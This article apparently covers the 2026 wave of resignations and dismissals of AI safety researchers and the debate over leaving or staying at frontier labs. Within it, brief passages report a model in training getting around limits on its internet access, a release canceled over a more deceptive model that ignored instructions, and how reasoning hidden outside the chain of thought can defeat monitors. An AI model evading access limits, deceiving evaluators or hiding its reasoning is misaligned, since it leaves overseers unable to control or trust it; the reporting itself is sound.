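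In 2024, OpenAI told Leopold Aschenbrenner which document had led to his dismissal, and he could defend it publicly. thezvi suspected that this made the company more guarded in 2026, and noted that most outsiders who discussed the case believed the researchers. OpenAI's record makes the outsiders' distrust of the company understandable, but it is not evidence about what the three researchers did.

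### Confidentiality and outside evaluators

After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI let METR staff and a contractor from Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, work in its offices for six days. Korbak was their technical contact. Investigators cannot read everything in six days, so they need someone who knows which records matter and which odd results have innocent explanations. A contract that gives evaluators access to documents does not provide this knowledge, because it is not written down.

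Companies have good reasons to keep model designs secret, since a rival could copy them. But the design also affects what an evaluator can conclude. If METR reads a model's chain of thought and finds no sign of deception, that is fairly reassuring when the model does most of its reasoning there, but much less so when it reasons mostly in internal numbers. An evaluator who can't see the design may not know where the reasoning happens.

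In October, Anthropic agreed to give METR staff "employee-like access" to its offices, tools and systems, but told its employees not to share model architectures or designs. OpenAI said it had run a pilot with METR and Redwood researchers inside the company. METR said OpenAI had redacted some of the findings it could share, according to Hindustan Times.

In their letter, the three dismissed researchers asked OpenAI to keep its promise to embed outside assessors, preserve its ability to monitor its models, and protect open discussion with outside researchers. OpenAI said it agreed and was finalizing contracts with assessors. The researchers also wanted the company to state how employees may work with outside organizations. That request would be easy to meet and might do the most good, because employees can work within strict rules that are clear, but vague rules make it safest to say nothing.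 In The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*, Wang worried that employees would be "too afraid to tell the auditors what's really going on".

Pamela Mishkin, a former member of AGI Readiness who has since left OpenAI, similarly said that embedded evaluators need safety researchers whom both the executives and the evaluators trust.

### David Robinson's case against trial and error

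David Robinson resigned from OpenAI in the same week as the dismissals. He had worked there for three and a half years, led the drafting of the current Preparedness Framework and overseen the safety reports for 12 major launches. Talking Points Memo's *Oh Hey, More AI Stuff* described him as a link between the technical teams and the public, not a programmer. A successor can copy the format of his reports but will probably find it harder to learn which team to press for a missing result a few days before a launch.

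On October 3 The Atlantic published David Robinson's essay, "I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken". He mainly criticized iterative deployment, OpenAI's practice of releasing systems and strengthening the safeguards as problems appear. Robinson argued that this approach makes periodic failures inevitable and that these failures become more harmful as models become more capable. The Indian Express quoted the essay in its headline, *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’*. Robinson told NPR that iterative deployment had worked well for chatbots but did not suit agents that act in the world, according to WBOI's *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture* (2026).

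In one of his examples, a model in training got around limits on its internet access after OpenAI had tightened security following the Hugging Face break-in. The monitoring system should have shut the model down automatically but only alerted staff, according to Globes' *בכיר נוסף עוזב את OpenAI ומזהיר*.

One of the two changes Robinson proposed was for AI companies to rely more on safety experts from other fields, such as nuclear power and aviation. In aviation, for example, other checks can catch a tired mechanic's mistake before it causes a crash. As far as he knew, he had never met an OpenAI colleague with experience in such fields, so the company may have lacked this expertise even before it closed its safety teams.

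He also wanted new science to ensure that models make safe choices when nobody is watching, and wanted it before anyone builds significantly more capable ones. He considered alignment an unsolved scientific problem that more effort or money alone would not solve. This second change is close to Superalignment's original purpose.

OpenAI replied that it was making sure its models didn't become more capable than it could "safely manage and secure", and that it paused training or held models back when necessary. It also said it was working more with outside evaluators and improving its monitoring, according to Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’*.

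Some of the reactions Zvi collected were about iterative deployment itself. Miles Brundage regretted having helped spread the idea. He still thought companies should learn from real use, but that they should not release products with known flaws. An OpenAI employee who posts as "roon" called the approach "a massive success" because, if further scaling is now too dangerous, iterative deployment is how people found out. That defense works only as long as the failures are small enough to recover from. Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's former chief futurist, agreed with Robinson that professional safety engineering was not well enough established in AI.

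### Bengio's argument for leaving

Bengio's research helped lay the foundations of modern AI. His essay for Transformer, *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (Bengio, 2026), is an open letter to researchers he had trained or influenced. His argument has five main premises:

1. Companies are building increasingly capable systems that they don't know how to control, and no level of risk of catastrophe is acceptable.
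2. Safety work inside the companies isn't slowing the race enough, partly because it sometimes conflicts with making the next model easier to ship.
3. The chief executives speak openly about the danger, but shareholders, profits and rivals keep them racing. Each company says that it must win because it would use the technology more responsibly than its competitors or China.
4. Governments are unlikely to regulate the companies adequately in time.
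5. Researchers have somewhere else to go. He founded LawZero, a nonprofit in Montreal, in 2025 to build AI that is safe by design, and Canada and Germany had just committed more than $200 million to it.

He concluded that people who truly prioritize safety should leave. He warned them to distrust their reasons for staying, because for years he had played down the risks so he could keep doing work he loved. He quoted Coxon's description of an "almost resignation" at the labs, where people accept the race and try to do their own part safely.

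The first four premises, if true, show that the labs are dangerous, but not that the labs become safer when a cautious person leaves. That also depends on what the person does next and who takes over the job. The fifth premise addresses only part of this. LawZero's $200 million is about a fifth of what Safe Superintelligence raised in late 2024, and Safe Superintelligence still had far less computing power than the large labs. Bengio is also recruiting, so he has an interest in the outcome.

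Anthropic's history also complicates his argument. By some accounts, its founders left OpenAI partly over safety, and he now wants people to leave Anthropic. LawZero may avoid the same path because it has no shareholders, although OpenAI also began as a nonprofit.

### The case for staying

Bengio acknowledged the best reason to stay, which is that people inside the labs have far more information and resources than the public. Some researchers go further and say nobody can learn to make powerful AI safe from a distance. NDTV's *"AI Could Kill All Humans", Then Why Race To Build It* compared this work to testing a spacecraft, which eventually requires going to space. The newest and most dangerous behavior may also appear in the labs' unreleased models months before it appears in released ones.

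Hubinger is the clearest example of someone who accepts much of Coxon's warning and has stayed. In his reply to Coxon, he wrote "I believe Anthropic is trying its best," a modest defense of the company that he gave alongside his estimate of the chance of extinction.

People who stay may also influence launches. On September 28 OpenAI canceled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, who runs its safety systems, said the model had done poorly on alignment tests and was more deceptive, according to Voice of Sikkim's *David Robinson OpenAI Resignation*. This is good evidence that safety tests can stop a product. The Straits Times' *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info* reported that the model also frequently ignored instructions, which customers would have disliked too, so the cancellation is weaker evidence of what happens when safety and sales conflict.

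The last argument is that less cautious people will take over the empty posts. Before her dismissal, Wang signed a petition asking the US government to pace AI development. She estimated that its 1,386 signers made up about 8–10% of frontier lab employees, which implies a total workforce of roughly 14,000 to 17,000. If every signer resigned, the remaining employees, about 90–92% of the total, would probably be less worried, on average, than the full workforce had been. The labs would find it harder to replace the signers if many of them were senior or worked in the same few teams.

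Rob Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, argued in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies* that staff should object loudly inside the companies and sometimes quit and speak out. Companies listen partly because they fear that staff will decide they are "the bad guys", which would make it harder to keep and hire talented people. On this view, staff have influence partly because they might leave, and they lose some of it once they do.

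### How earlier leavers and stayers have fared

There is little evidence so far that reckless people take over safety posts. OpenAI has twice replaced the head of Safety Systems with someone who already worked on safety, and it hired a head of Preparedness from Anthropic. The greater danger seems to be that the company will eliminate the post, as OpenAI did with Brundage's when it closed AGI Readiness. Someone deciding whether to leave has reason to ask whether the company is likely to keep the post.

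Public departures have had mixed results. OpenAI dropped its threat to former employees' vested equity within weeks of Daniel Kokotajlo's refusal to sign, after journalists published the documents. But it closed another team five months after Leike made a broader complaint about its priorities. A specific practice that people can check seems easier to change from outside than a company's priorities.

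Coxon's resignation may have had the largest effect. Later in September, Dario Amodei called for a slowdown and for outside evaluators to work inside the labs, and Zvi credited Coxon with the "tipping point" in a wave of public concern. But METR had published its findings on the Hugging Face break-in shortly before Coxon resigned, and Korbak had helped METR from inside OpenAI, so people who had stayed also contributed to the change in mood.

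Some of those who stayed had little success. Robinson helped write the rules that can force OpenAI to halt a model, but concluded that the pace of work made it nearly impossible to fundamentally change the company's thinking from inside, according to Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken* (2026). Korbak posted on September 11 that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did but very happy to be allowed to say so. OpenAI dismissed him 20 days later, though nobody has shown that the post was a reason.

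Alex Turner, an alignment researcher at Google DeepMind, organized a petition of more than 250 employees over a deal with the Pentagon and sent the leadership a 25-page alternative proposal. He resigned in July because he thought the deal lacked binding limits on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. NDTV's *OpenAI Has Been Very Bad For The World* (2026) reports that Google says it still opposes domestic mass surveillance and autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. Turner says these commitments don't bind the company.

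New York Magazine interviewed eight people who had left OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind over several years. *为什么顶尖的AI研究员，开始纷纷叛逃自己所在的公司？* (不懂经, 2026), a Chinese summary of the article, reports that leaders would listen earnestly, promise changes and then not act. Most of the interviewees had known about the risks when they joined, but they lost trust in the companies. Because all eight had left, their interviews can't show how often researchers who stay persuade managers to fix problems.

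### Where they went

| Name | Former job | Departure | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alex Turner | Alignment researcher, Google DeepMind | Resigned, July 2026 | Public criticism; no new employer known |
| Joe Benton | Manager of Scalable Oversight, Anthropic | Left, late August | Joining METR |
| Jacob Coxon | Pretraining researcher, Anthropic | Resigned, September 8 | Leaving the AI industry |
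| Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni, Jasmine Wang | Safety and alignment researchers, OpenAI | Dismissed, October 1 | No new employers known |
| David Robinson | Head of safety reports, OpenAI | Resigned, around October 1 | Public criticism; no new employer known |
| Pamela Mishkin | Economic researcher, OpenAI | By October; date unknown | Unknown |

The entry for Coxon comes from a report in BNN Bloomberg's *‘They’re playing with our lives’* (2026), published the day after he resigned, so his plans may have changed. None of these people is known to have joined another frontier lab, whereas in 2024 Anthropic was the most common destination for alignment researchers leaving OpenAI. The difference may reflect Bengio's view that the whole group of companies is the problem, or the short time since these people left.

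Benton's move doesn't fall clearly on either side of the argument about staying. METR will have employee-like access to Anthropic, so if METR assigns him there, he could again examine some of the company's systems without working for it. But the agreement would bar his former colleagues from telling him about the design of Anthropic's newest models.
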